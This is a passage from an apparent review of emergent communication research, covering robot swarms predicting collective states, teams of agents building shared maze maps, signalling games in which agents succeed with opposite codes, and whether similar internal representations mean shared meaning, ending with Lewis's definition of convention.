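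## Swarms and shared maps: facts spread across the whole team

In most of the experiments so far, at least one agent had direct access to the fact that a message had to convey. The scout saw the slab, and the oracle had the goal on its map. Whether a swarm of robots is connected, however, is a collective state. The swarm can split into two groups while every robot still has neighbours close by and observes nothing unusual, so the robots can reliably tell whether it has split only by pooling what they know.

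*One Future, Every Robot* (Gazzaev, Gavrilov and Muravyov, 2026) tested whether every robot in a simulated swarm can work out such facts for itself. In its method, Collective-State JEPA (CS-JEPA), each robot predicts the near future of the whole swarm from its own recent history and its neighbours' messages. No robot reads another's prediction, and the method does not average the predictions.

### How a robot predicts the swarm

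The swarms have three tasks: flocking, moving into formation and spreading out to cover an area. At every step, each robot receives its own position and velocity, a flag showing that it is active, and a two-number task vector. In flocking, this vector is the desired heading, which is the same for every robot. In the other tasks, it points from the robot to its assigned target. A robot cannot sense its neighbours and learns about them only from messages.

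Each message consists of 64 numbers, which are the sender's entire recurrent memory from the previous step. The receiver averages the messages that arrive and updates its own memory:

h̄ᵢ(t−1) = (1/|Nᵢ|) Σⱼ hⱼ(t−1)

hᵢ(t) = GRU( eᵢ(t), h̄ᵢ(t−1), hᵢ(t−1) )

Here Nᵢ is the set of robot i's neighbours, eᵢ(t) is its encoded observation, and GRU is a standard recurrent network. Because a sender's memory reflects the messages it received earlier, information can travel one link further at each step. A robot makes its prediction from 16 steps of history, which allows 15 rounds of messages. In a ring of 18 robots, the farthest one is nine links away, so information about it can arrive in time. But averaging weakens the signal, and training has to counteract this. If each robot passed on the average of its two neighbours' messages, every link would halve the signal, and the two shortest paths together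 would deliver 1/256 of it.

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a kind of network that learns to predict a summary of the future instead of its raw details. To produce the summary, an encoder turns each robot's future state into 64 numbers, eⱼ. The program then averages these around 16 fixed points on a four-by-four grid, giving more weight to nearby robots:

zₖ = [ Σⱼ wⱼₖeⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼₖ , Σⱼ wⱼₖ / N ], with wⱼₖ = exp( −‖pⱼ − aₖ‖² / 2σ² )

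where pⱼ is a robot's position, aₖ is a grid point, N is the number of robots and σ is 0.22. The last entry measures how many robots are near the point. With one more set of numbers for the whole swarm, the summary has 17 × 65 = 1,105 numbers, however many robots there are. It amounts to a coarse map of where the robots will be and what they will be doing.

The loss trains every robot to predict the same summary of the true future, two and four steps ahead, but doesn't reward robots for matching one another. A further term trains each robot to predict its own future state, so that it doesn't lose information about itself.

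Gazzaev and colleagues then freeze the network and fit a ridge probe (a linear probe with a penalty on large weights) to estimate ten quantities from each robot's four-step prediction: polarisation (how closely the robots' headings match), alignment with the target, cohesion, dispersion, angular momentum, connectivity, the number of clusters, the share of robots in collisions, mean speed and a task score.

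Unlike the probe in the coin-toss example, this one receives a single robot's prediction at a time, so any combining of information must have happened inside the swarm. Because the probe is applied to predictions instead of messages, and predictions also draw on the robot's own history, a good score doesn't show how much of the information came from messages.

### Why accuracy needs agreement, and agreement needs accuracy

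Gazzaev and colleagues score the decoded predictions in two ways. For N robots and ten quantities,

accuracy error = (1/10N) Σᵢ Σ_d ( (ŷᵢ_d − y_d) / s_d )²

disagreement = (1/10N) Σᵢ Σ_d ( ŷᵢ_d − ȳ_d )²

where ŷᵢ_d is the value of quantity d decoded from robot i, y_d is the true value, s_d is a fixed physical scale, and ȳ_d is the average over robots. Lower is better for both.

Measuring disagreement alone is not enough, because robots can agree on useless predictions. If every robot always predicted the same constant, disagreement would be zero, just as constant messages produce perfect protocol symmetry. Measuring accuracy alone is not enough either, because two swarms with the same average error may differ in whether their robots err together or contradict one another.

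The two measures are not independent, however. For one quantity with a scale of 1, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = (ȳ − y)² + disagreement

Disagreement can therefore never exceed the error, so robots that all predict accurately must agree. Every robot trains on the same target, which makes it less surprising than it first seems that agreement improves without a consensus term.

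Gazzaev and colleagues argue that improving on both measures at once rules out a collapse to one uninformative prediction. This depends on how good the comparison method is. Suppose the true polarisation is 0.8 and three robots make these predictions:

| Predictions | Squared error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

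The constant predictions in the middle row carry no information, yet they score better than the bottom row on both measures. To rule out collapse, a method has to score better than a constant guess, such as the average value in the probe's training episodes.

### The comparison and its results

The comparison method, Future-Recon, has the same encoder, messages, predictor and starting weights, and the same number of parameters once deployed. But it learns to predict the robots' raw positions, velocities and task vectors, averaged over the same grid. A difference between the methods should therefore come from the training target.

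Gazzaev and colleagues trained both methods on 120 episodes with 10 or 18 robots, linked in small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long. Each robot had at most four neighbours. They fitted the probes on 6, 12 or 24 labelled episodes and combined the three errors, giving the middle one double weight. They tested on separate episodes of the same kind, on two new kinds of network, and on swarms of 36, 72 and 108 robots, up to six times the size of the largest training swarm.

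The test episodes are separate, so episode leakage cannot raise the scores, even though the ridge probe has 11,060 adjustable weights. Gazzaev and colleagues also removed the episode clock from the robots' inputs. If swarms become more orderly over time, a robot with a clock could guess the polarisation without knowing anything about its neighbours.

CS-JEPA did better on both measures in every test. The table gives the reductions in error from the initial five training runs.

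| Test episodes | Reduction in accuracy error | Reduction in disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind as in training | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Ring network | 0.057 | 0.099 |
| Nearest-neighbour network | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| 36, 72 or 108 robots | 0.043 | 0.079 |

In a replication with new training runs, the accuracy error was 28.4% lower than Future-Recon's on familiar episodes and 64.4% to 75.6% lower on new networks and larger swarms. Disagreement again fell in every run.

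If both sets of runs had similar errors, these figures imply absolute errors of about 0.016 for Future-Recon and 0.012 for CS-JEPA on familiar episodes. In the other tests, Future-Recon's error would be roughly 0.06 to 0.09 and CS-JEPA's 0.01 to 0.03. The larger percentages would then come mainly from Future-Recon getting much worse.

A constant guess could be hard to beat here. If a quantity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 1/12 (about 0.083). Future-Recon may have done no better than that in the harder tests. CS-JEPA probably did better, but if the quantity rarely strays far from its average, a constant guess would have a much lower error than 0.083.

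In another comparison, greater agreement came with lower accuracy. Gazzaev and colleagues trained robots directly on the labelled quantities, and in all four tests these robots disagreed less than CS-JEPA's but were less accurate.

### What happens without messages

Gazzaev and colleagues did test trained robots without working messages, in an experiment on communication faults. They used earlier versions of both methods and fitted the probes on 12 episodes. The table shows how much lower CS-JEPA's accuracy error was than Future-Recon's, so a negative number means CS-JEPA did worse. The errors are on a different scale from those above.

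| Messages at test time | CS-JEPA's advantage | Runs in which it did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 3.75 | 5 of 5 |
| 20% lost | 2.04 | 5 of 5 |
| One step late | 2.55 | 5 of 5 |
| 20% lost and one step late | 1.23 | 2 of 5 |
| 40% lost | −6.24 | 0 of 5 |
| "Local only" | −300.93 | 0 of 5 |

"Local only" presumably means that no messages arrived. Since Future-Recon's error cannot be negative, CS-JEPA's must have been at least 300 in that condition. This is good evidence that CS-JEPA's predictions depend on messages, but the size of the error is a poor measure of how much information the messages carry, because an error that large suggests that the network failed on unfamiliar input. The ridge probe also penalized large weights only slightly, so it may have magnified any unusual prediction.

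They report no results for robots trained without messages from the start, which would show how much a robot can infer alone. A robot may be able to infer quite a lot. It can tell from the task vector whether the swarm is flocking, and flocks presumably have higher polarisation than swarms that are spreading out. A robot that has settled into the desired heading also has some reason to expect that the others have too. *SyncSBC* (2026) builds on this kind of clue, proposing a classifier with which each robot identifies the whole swarm's behaviour from its own sensor history, without a central system.

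What messages add can be written as a difference in mutual information:

I(T; O, M) − I(T; O) = I(T; M | O)

where T is the collective quantity, O is the robot's own history and M is the messages it has received. A researcher could estimate this by comparing the original robots with robots that trained with an empty channel. Receivers given messages from a different swarm doing the same task would provide a further check, since they could still identify the task but their messages would describe the wrong robots.

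### A common frame from the start

Each robot receives its own position, without sensor noise, in coordinates that the whole swarm shares, which makes pooling much easier. If two robots stand at 2 and 6 on a line, the average of their positions, 4, is the centre of the pair. If each robot measured from its own starting point, both might report 0, and the average would contain no information about where they are relative to each other.

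Gazzaev and colleagues say that CS-JEPA also kept its advantage over Future-Recon in a "translation-free" control. If that control removed absolute positions, as its name suggests, the advantage doesn't depend on them. The robots would probably still share a reference for direction, since their velocities and task vectors use common axes.

Training also requires the true future of the whole swarm, which a simulator can provide but a team of real robots usually cannot observe. After training, the robots no longer need it.

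CS-JEPA is only partly a case of emergent communication. Training determined what the 64 numbers in a message carry. But a robot doesn't learn what to send, because it always sends its whole memory, and the designers chose the summary that messages help to predict. The messages aren't trained with reward. All robots run the same network, so, as in SCALE-COMM, they never have to develop a common protocol. The experiment is better evidence that robots can learn to pool information through a channel than that they can invent a language for collective facts.

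### Better predictions, similar choices

Gazzaev and colleagues also checked whether the predictions help robots act. Each robot estimated the value of 25 candidate plans, based on task progress, connectivity and collisions. CS-JEPA's estimates had a 45% lower error than Future-Recon's, and their correlation with the plans' true scores was 0.48, compared with 0.35 for Future-Recon.

Yet the robots did not choose better plans. Regret, the gap in score between the best plan and the chosen one, differed by 0.0007 in Future-Recon's favour, well within the uncertainty. A robot only needs to identify the best plan, so more accurate estimates for the other 24 may not change its choice. In a separate test with robots controlling themselves, connectivity was slightly higher with CS-JEPA, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

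They also fitted probes to warn of robot failures as up to half the swarm gradually stopped working. Average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks true warnings above false ones, was 0.90 to 0.91 for CS-JEPA and 0.89 to 0.90 for Future-Recon. Random ranking would score the share of positive cases, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 in these tests, so most of the probes' score may reflect how common the failures were.

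### Building a joint map of a maze

Knowledge of a maze's layout is also spread across a team when each member has explored only part of it. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated agents, usually two to four, to search 3D mazes for a hidden target. Each agent has a forward-facing camera with a 75-degree field of view and can communicate only with partners within five cells.

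The agents build a joint map in five steps:

1. A recurrent network tracks the agent's position and heading by adding up its movements from a known starting position.
2. Another network converts the camera image into a small overhead map. It learns this from examples that include the correct map.
3. The agent adds this piece to its larger map at its estimated position.
4. To communicate, the agent compresses its map into a short list of numbers and broadcasts it together with its position.
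5. The receiver reconstructs the map and merges it with its own by fixed rules. Newer information replaces older, more confident estimates replace less confident ones, and walls take priority over free space when confidence is equal.

The compression network trains on the loss

L = reconstruction error + β · D_KL( q(z | map) ‖ p(z) )

where z is the compressed message. The second term measures how far the distribution of messages for a given map, q, departs from a fixed distribution, p, that is the same for all maps. If the two were identical, messages would carry no information about the map. A larger β therefore produces more compressed messages and less accurate reconstructions. In the standard configuration, the network reduces 4,096 map cells to 128 numbers with less than 5% error.

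Fang and colleagues say the aim is to send the information that most reduces a partner's uncertainty about what it will see next. However, the decoder they specify receives only the message, not what the partner already knows, so training does little to make the encoder leave out parts of the maze that a particular partner has already explored.

The joint map pools what the agents have seen, so it can cover more area than any single agent has visited. But most of the pooling follows rules that the researchers wrote. Known starting positions put all the maps in one coordinate system, and the merging rules determine how they fit together. The agents learn how to compress a map and when to send it.

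Even the timing of messages relies partly on designed inputs. An agent starts with about ten messages per episode and regains one every 60 steps, and a small classifier controls when it sends them. Agents sent many messages from junctions and from deep inside dead ends, which makes sense because a partner can then avoid the dead end. The classifier's inputs include whether the agent is at a junction, in a corridor, at a dead end or in an open area, so the agents didn't have to discover these categories.

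### Less bandwidth

Fang and colleagues compared this system with agents that broadcast everything, while reducing the capacity of the channel:

| Share of targets found | 128 bits per step | 4 bits per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned communication | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| Full broadcast | 67.6% | 28.6% |

The learned system lost 9 percentage points and full broadcast lost 39. The size of an uncompressed map helps explain the difference. At one bit per cell, a map of 4,096 cells takes 32 steps to send at 128 bits per step, but 1,024 steps at 4 bits per step. By the time the slower map arrived, the partner might have explored the same corridors itself.

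The advantage is large enough to be convincing at 4 bits but uncertain at 128 bits, where the gap is 6 points. Fang and colleagues say they generally average results over 100 episodes, which would give that gap a standard error of more than 6 points.

The comparison also combines two changes, because the learned system both compresses its maps and chooses when to send them. Testing it against agents that send equally compressed maps at regular intervals, with the same number of bits, would separate the two effects. The bandwidth results concern efficiency, and a good file compressor might produce a similar pattern without the agents developing a common language.

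### Units that respond to a partner's location

Fang and colleagues also looked for units in the agents that represent a partner's location. They call these artificial social place cells, after neurons in bats that respond to another bat's location.

The units belong to a separate module that tracks both agents. It receives the agent's own velocity and an estimate of the partner's velocity from watching the partner move. It starts from both agents' known positions and learns to predict where each will be, which way each will face, and how far apart they will be.

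To find out what a unit responds to, Fang and colleagues recorded its activity while only the agent moved, while only the partner moved, while both moved and while neither did. They plotted the activity as a map:

R(i, j) = total activity at square (i, j) / time spent at square (i, j)

A unit that represents the partner's location should be active when the partner crosses a particular area and nearly silent when only the agent itself moves. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between each unit's activity and the two agents' positions. Some units carried information mainly about the agent's own position, others mainly about the partner's, and a third group about both. The share of specialised units grew during training, so random starting weights alone don't explain them.

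Which coordinates the units use is less clear. While the agent stands in column 2, a unit for "partner in column 5" and a unit for "partner three columns to my right" both respond when the partner is in column 5. After the agent moves to column 4, the first unit should still respond to a partner in column 5, but the second should respond to one in column 7. Fang and colleagues describe the tuning as being within the observer's reference frame, but the module's training targets are positions in the maze. Repeating the recordings with the agent in different places would show which description fits.

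### Does the tuning show that agents use the map?

The units track the partner, not the walls and open space that the joint map records. Their information comes from known starting positions and observed movement rather than from messages, so even perfectly tuned units would not show what the messages contain. Training required the module to predict the partner's position, so it is not surprising that the units carry it. The more interesting result is that the network used partly separate units for the two agents instead of mixing their positions throughout.

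Tuning, like a probe score, is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues therefore disabled 20 units tuned to the distance between the agents. The module then predicted distance less accurately than with 20 random units disabled, which is good evidence that it uses the tuned units for these predictions.

In the maze task, removing the whole module made agents less efficient and lowered their collaboration score. But the program also uses the module's distance estimates to decide which partners are close enough to receive messages. Agents without the module may have done worse because their messages didn't arrive, rather than because they lacked a representation of their partners.

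The design of the system is better evidence that agents use their maps. An agent chooses where to explore using only 48 numbers that summarise its map, so any change to these numbers can affect where it goes. For each of 16 regions, the numbers show how much is explored, how much is walkable and whether an agent is there. A standard path-planning program then finds a route on the same map.

Fang and colleagues tested whether a partner's contribution matters by changing the messages. In one experiment, an agent at a fork had to choose between a path the team knew and an unexplored one. Over 150 trials per condition, agents that received messages chose the unexplored path significantly more often than agents that received none.

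In another experiment, Fang and colleagues replaced true messages with ones previously associated with a false target, and the receiver headed for the false target. This is stronger evidence than a drop in success when messages are removed, because the receiver's behaviour changed in the direction that the false content predicted. They illustrate the effect with example routes and don't report how often it occurred.

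The false message concerned the target, so the experiment doesn't show how much agents rely on the layout they receive from partners. A researcher could test this by adding a false wall to a partner's map, across a corridor the receiver has never visited. A receiver that relies on its partner's map would take a longer route to avoid the false wall.

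## Success and similarity without shared meaning

When a false message sends a receiver to a false target, the receiver has clearly used the message. That doesn't show that the agents share a meaning, which would require all of them to use the message and respond to it in the same way. Shared meaning is easier to study in small games without navigation, where researchers can check every signal. In some of these games, agents earn full reward while using the same signals in opposite ways. In others, the agents' internal representations match each other almost perfectly but don't reflect what the pictures they see show.

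### Full reward with opposite codes

These games follow a model that Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, which cannot observe the state. The receiver then acts, and both agents earn the same reward if the action suits the state.

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, had pairs of agents play this game, and each agent sometimes sent and sometimes received. The state is red or green, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Each state has one right action, but the agents don't know which. As sender, an agent tallies the reward each signal has earned in each state. As receiver, it keeps a separate tally of the reward each action has earned in response to each signal. The sender finds out the reward but never the receiver's action.

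Suppose that "open" is right for red and "close" for green. Training can then end like this:

| Agent | Sends for red | Sends for green | Response to x | Response to y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | x | y | close | open |
| B | y | x | open | close |

Every exchange succeeds, although x stands for red when A sends it and green when B does. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding. They ran the experiment 1,000 times, and after 10,000 rounds the pairs always earned full reward. In about 40% of runs, the sender would nearly always have responded to its own signal as the receiver did, and in another 40% it almost never would have.

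A third agent removes the problem, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Let sᵢ be 1 if agent i sends x for red and −1 if it sends y, and let rᵢ be 1 if it responds to x with the right action for red and −1 otherwise. Agent j can understand agent i only if sᵢ = rⱼ. With two agents, this requires s_A = r_B and s_B = r_A, which leaves A free to send one code and respond to another. If three agents all play with one another, then

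s_A = r_B = s_C = r_A

so each agent must respond to the code it sends. In the experiment, groups of three almost always converged on one code, and a fourth agent could join them without trouble. When a third agent joined established pairs, average reward recovered to only 80% of the maximum. Groups of three in which two members never met did no better than pairs at finding a common code, so having three agents isn't enough by itself.

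"Misunderstanding" may be too strong a word, because B acts correctly for the state that A observed. The agents resemble two people who each speak their own language and understand the other's. They lack a common code, and pairing A with a copy of itself, as Graesser and colleagues did in their caption game, would show this because every exchange would fail. The algebra also assumes that a receiver responds to x the same way whoever sends it, which may not hold in Find-Goal.

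### Agents that communicate about noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied a game with photographs instead of two states. The sender and receiver see pictures of two different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which picture is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver, who sees the pictures in random order, has to choose the target. In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two things, which should encourage symbols that mean "beaver" rather than "the brownish picture".

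A pretrained vision network first turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and each agent then converts these into its own internal vector. To compare the agents, Bouchacourt and Baroni used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. If uᵢ and vᵢ are two networks' vectors for picture i, the RSA score is

RSA = ρ( cos(uᵢ, uⱼ), cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) ) over all pairs i < j

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The score is high if pictures that are similar for one network are also similar for the other. It has the same form as topographic similarity, but never compares uᵢ with vᵢ directly, so the two networks' vectors can have different lengths or point in unrelated directions.

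For example, suppose one agent represents three pictures as (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and another has the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The two agents' vectors for each picture have a cosine similarity of 0. But within each agent, the three pairs of pictures have similarities of 0.8, 0 and 0.6, so the RSA score is 1.

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of agents on each version and counted a pair as successful if it chose correctly at least 80% of the time:

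| Game | Outcome | Pairs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same photographs | Success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs | Failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs | Success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs | Failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The successful agents agreed closely with each other but only weakly with the vision network's description of the pictures. Pairs that failed still scored 0.74 (bottom row), so RSA is not a reliable test of communication.

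Pictures of the same thing became less alike inside the agents in both versions. Two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against one innocent explanation for the weak agreement, that the agents had stopped distinguishing one beaver from another because the game never required it. In that case, pictures of the same thing should have become more alike.

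Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the picture vectors with random numbers. The table shows how often agents chose the target. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Random numbers don't depict kinds of thing, such as beavers, so these agents can't have relied on symbols for them. A rule such as "send x if the target has the larger value in position 7, otherwise y" would explain the result, because it works for almost any two vectors. Under this rule, x indicates how the target compares with the other picture but not what the target is.

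To test for such comparisons, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target in 1,000 random pairs. The sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sender that ignored the other picture and spread its targets evenly over 100 symbols would also change symbols 99% of the time. Keeping the target and replacing only the other picture would have been a better test. But they report the same patterns with as few as two symbols. If that includes the success on random numbers, it strongly supports their explanation. A two-symbol code that described only the target would give both pictures the same symbol half the time, so it would succeed at most 75% of the time.

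*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that experiments like this one keep the vision network fixed, so they show how a language relates to the network's output but not how communication and perception affect each other.

### Why discrimination doesn't require consistent messages

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically how such protocols can succeed. When there are more inputs than messages, some inputs must share a message. In a meaningful language, one would expect those inputs to have something in common.

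They call a protocol S semantically consistent if two random inputs with the same message are closer together, on average, than two random inputs in general:

E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² | S(x₁) = S(x₂) ] < E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² ]

This is the same as requiring the average variance of inputs that share a message to be lower than the variance of all inputs. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be at position 1, 2, 9 or 10 in a corridor, and the sender has two messages. The variance of all four positions is 16.25.

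| Code | Positions for message a | Positions for message b | Average variance within a message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sides | 1, 2 | 9, 10 | 0.25 |
| Alternating | 1, 9 | 2, 10 | 16 |
| Ends and middle | 1, 10 | 2, 9 | 16.25 |

The first code is consistent and the last is not. The alternating code just passes, which shows how weak the condition is.

Whether training favours the first code depends on the receiver's task. In a reconstruction task, the receiver has to produce the input from the message, and the loss is the squared distance between its answer and the truth. Its best answer to a message is the average of all inputs that share the message. Putting this answer into the loss gives

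Σₘ P(m) · Var( X | S(X) = m )

which is the average variance within a message. The best sender makes this as small as possible, as in k-means clustering, so it groups nearby inputs. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal protocol is then semantically consistent, provided that the sender is capable of at least one consistent protocol and the receiver can learn any function.

In a discrimination task, the receiver gets the message and d candidates, one of which is the target, and the others are random. The best receiver rules out candidates that would have had a different message and guesses among the rest. The loss becomes

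Σₘ P(m) · E log( 1 + Binomial(d − 1, P(m)) )

where the binomial term is the number of wrong candidates that share the target's message. Only the probabilities of the messages appear in this formula, and the inputs behind them don't. All three corridor codes use each message half the time, so with two candidates they all let the receiver choose correctly 75% of the time. More generally, assigning inputs to messages at random can be optimal, as long as the messages are equally common.

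Semantic consistency ignores how messages relate to one another. If every input has its own message, the variance within each message is zero and the protocol passes automatically. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which also covers messages that are merely close. Let ε_M be the smallest distance between two different messages. A protocol is spatially meaningful if, for every ε from 0 up to and including ε_M (but not 0 itself),

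E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² | ‖S(x₁) − S(x₂)‖ ≤ ε ] < E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² ]

Suppose the sender in the corridor has two symbols and sends aa for position 1, bb for 2, ab for 9 and ba for 10. Messages that differ in one symbol then belong to positions on opposite sides. The average squared distance between positions whose messages are equal or differ in one symbol is 43, compared with 32.5 for all pairs. The protocol is therefore not spatially meaningful, even though it identifies every position. Unlike topographic similarity, this definition places no condition on inputs with very different messages, so it allows synonyms.

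For reconstruction, Ben Zion and colleagues prove that the best sender for a given receiver is spatially meaningful under two conditions. The receiver's answer must not change too sharply between similar messages, and its error on every input must be at most a quarter of the average error from always giving the best single answer. For discrimination, they construct a case in which the same conditions hold but the best sender isn't spatially meaningful.

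### How trained agents behave

They then trained agents on images of coloured shapes and on handwritten digits, with messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. To estimate how much consistency came from grouping similar images, they compared the variance within messages before and after shuffling the images among messages. In the table, "correct choice" is the share of trials in which agents picked the target from 41 candidates. Agents trained to reconstruct chose the candidate nearest to their reconstruction.

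| Images and training | Correct choice | Variance within messages | After shuffling | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes, reconstruction | 31.6% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes, discrimination | 62.0% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| Digits, reconstruction | 88.0% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| Digits, discrimination | 78.8% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |

Reconstruction produced more consistent messages on both sets of images. But on shapes, the agents with less consistent messages chose correctly about twice as often, so success was a poor guide to consistency.

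Discrimination still did better than shuffling. The proofs show only that an inconsistent protocol can be optimal, and training may not find one. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which probably makes its messages somewhat consistent even when the task doesn't reward consistency. The theory also predicts that discrimination leads agents to use as many different messages as possible, but the discrimination agents used fewer than the reconstruction agents. A separate test of spatial meaningfulness was inconclusive.

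### What this suggests for a protocol trained by contrast

The contrastive loss in Find-Goal resembles a discrimination task. It treats the other messages in a batch as candidates and is low when messages from the same part of the same episode stand out among them. Ben Zion and colleagues show that when the candidates are the whole dataset, the best protocols maximise the mutual information between inputs and messages. Mutual information does not depend on distance, so it would stay the same if the messages for two goal locations were swapped.

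So even if the Find-Goal loss maximises mutual information, as Lo and colleagues argue, that gives no reason to expect similar messages for goals that are close together. The proofs don't cover this case directly, since Find-Goal messages are continuous and the loss compares messages with one another instead of training a receiver to choose. The loss also rewards similar messages for an agent's successive views, which may give the messages some order. But if messages do become less similar as goals move apart, that is probably due largely to the agents' networks or inputs.

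The guarantee for reconstruction is also limited to what the receiver reconstructs. An autoencoding agent in Find-Goal reconstructs its own view, so its messages can be consistent about views without being consistent about locations. This fits the autoencoding agents' goal-distance results, which show no trend.

A researcher could measure how consistently Find-Goal messages relate to the goal's location by clustering the messages and calculating the variance of the goal's position within each cluster. For a goal placed at random on the 169 open squares, the total variance of its row and column is 14 + 14 = 28. If the variance were well below 28 in clusters that span many episodes, it would show that similar messages go with goals that are close together. Shuffling the goal locations among episodes would give the chance level.

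### Similar geometry without communication

Agents can also develop similar representations without exchanging any messages. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of vision networks on different views of the same things, with no shared weights or communication between them. One network might learn from a car's front camera and the other from its rear camera. Each network saw part of an image and learned to predict its own internal description of the hidden parts.

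Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a single matrix W could translate one network's vectors into the other's:

z⁽²⁾(s) ≈ W z⁽¹⁾(s)

Here s is a state of the world, such as one moment on the road, and z⁽¹⁾ and z⁽²⁾ are the two networks' vectors for it. Each vector has 384 numbers, so W has 384 × 384 = 147,456. To fit W, they recorded both networks' vectors for the same states, put them on a standard scale, and minimised

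Σₙ ‖ zₙ⁽²⁾ − W zₙ⁽¹⁾ ‖²

with a small penalty on large weights where necessary. They then measured R² on states that they had not used for fitting. They also used W to put both networks' vectors in the same coordinates and checked how many of each state's ten nearest neighbours the networks had in common.

| Views | R² | Neighbours in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects photographed from 0° and 160° | 0.891 | 73% |
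| Car's front and rear cameras | 0.852 | 66% |
| Car's front and side cameras | 0.838 | 64% |
| Objects, pixels shuffled | 0.616 | 14% |

For the photographed objects, the most that W stretched any direction was 1.68 times the least, so W was fairly close to a rotation.

An R² of 0.62 for shuffled pixels is high for images with no visible objects, so simple properties such as overall brightness may account for part of the other scores. The drop in neighbours is more convincing. In the driving data, Zhang and colleagues kept each timestamp on one side of the split. If they assigned timestamps at random, almost identical moments from one drive could still appear on both sides, as in episode leakage. For ordinary photographs, they report an R² of 0.873 in one comparison and 0.489 in another without explaining the difference.

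The effect also isn't special to their training method. On the photographed objects, a contrastive method called MoCo v3 reached an R² of 0.987.

Zhang and colleagues explain why the coordinates can differ. If a network f and its predictor p make perfect predictions, so do the network A·f(x) and the predictor A·p(A⁻¹z), for any invertible matrix A. Training therefore doesn't determine which coordinates a network uses. Zhang and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that two networks will learn the same facts.

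Next, they transferred a linear probe from one network to the other. A probe with weights a computes aᵀz⁽¹⁾. Since z⁽¹⁾ ≈ W⁻¹z⁽²⁾, the same probe should work on the second network with weights

a⁽²⁾ = (W⁻¹)ᵀa

and needs no further training. The translated probe was right 51.70% of the time, but the original probe was right 49.59% of the time on the second network without any translation. A gain of two points is weak evidence that W carries over what the probe needs. Zhang and colleagues give neither the chance level nor the probe's score on its own network, so it's unclear whether both scores are good or both are poor.

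Despite these doubts, the experiment is a useful warning about similarity between agents, because its networks developed similar geometry without a partner, messages or a common task. That similarity can't be a convention. It came from learning in similar ways about the same world. Three Find-Goal agents trained on the same grid would probably develop similar internal geometry for the same reason, so a high RSA score between them would not show that they had agreed on anything. Protocol symmetry is a harder test in this respect because it compares messages in the agents' own coordinates, without translating them.

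Conversely, two agents can represent the same facts even if the cosine similarity between their messages is low. In the example with three pictures, every cosine between the agents was 0, yet turning one agent's vectors by 90 degrees would have made them identical to the other's. The same may be true of contrastive Find-Goal teams from separate training runs, which could barely use one another's messages in cross-play. A researcher could give both teams the same observations, fit a linear map between their messages on some episodes, and test it on others. For messages of four numbers, the map needs only 16 weights and four offsets. If translating the messages let the teams finish sooner in cross-play, the original messages carried similar information in different codes.

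Agents can also agree on symbols without their internal representations becoming more similar. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), two agents name what they perceive with one of nine symbols. Communication raised their agreement on symbols from 0.01 to 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but hardly changed the structural similarity between their internal representations. This is unsurprising, since a choice among nine symbols carries little information about a continuous representation. However, very different perception seems to limit what agents can name together. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) reports that agents with strongly different vision networks developed fewer and coarser common expressions.

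### Lewis: meaning as a convention

For Lewis, a language is a function from sentences to meanings, and a community speaks the language by adopting that function as a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition. A regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
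3. everyone has about the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as all but at most one do;
5. everyone would have the same preference about some alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, if people followed that instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

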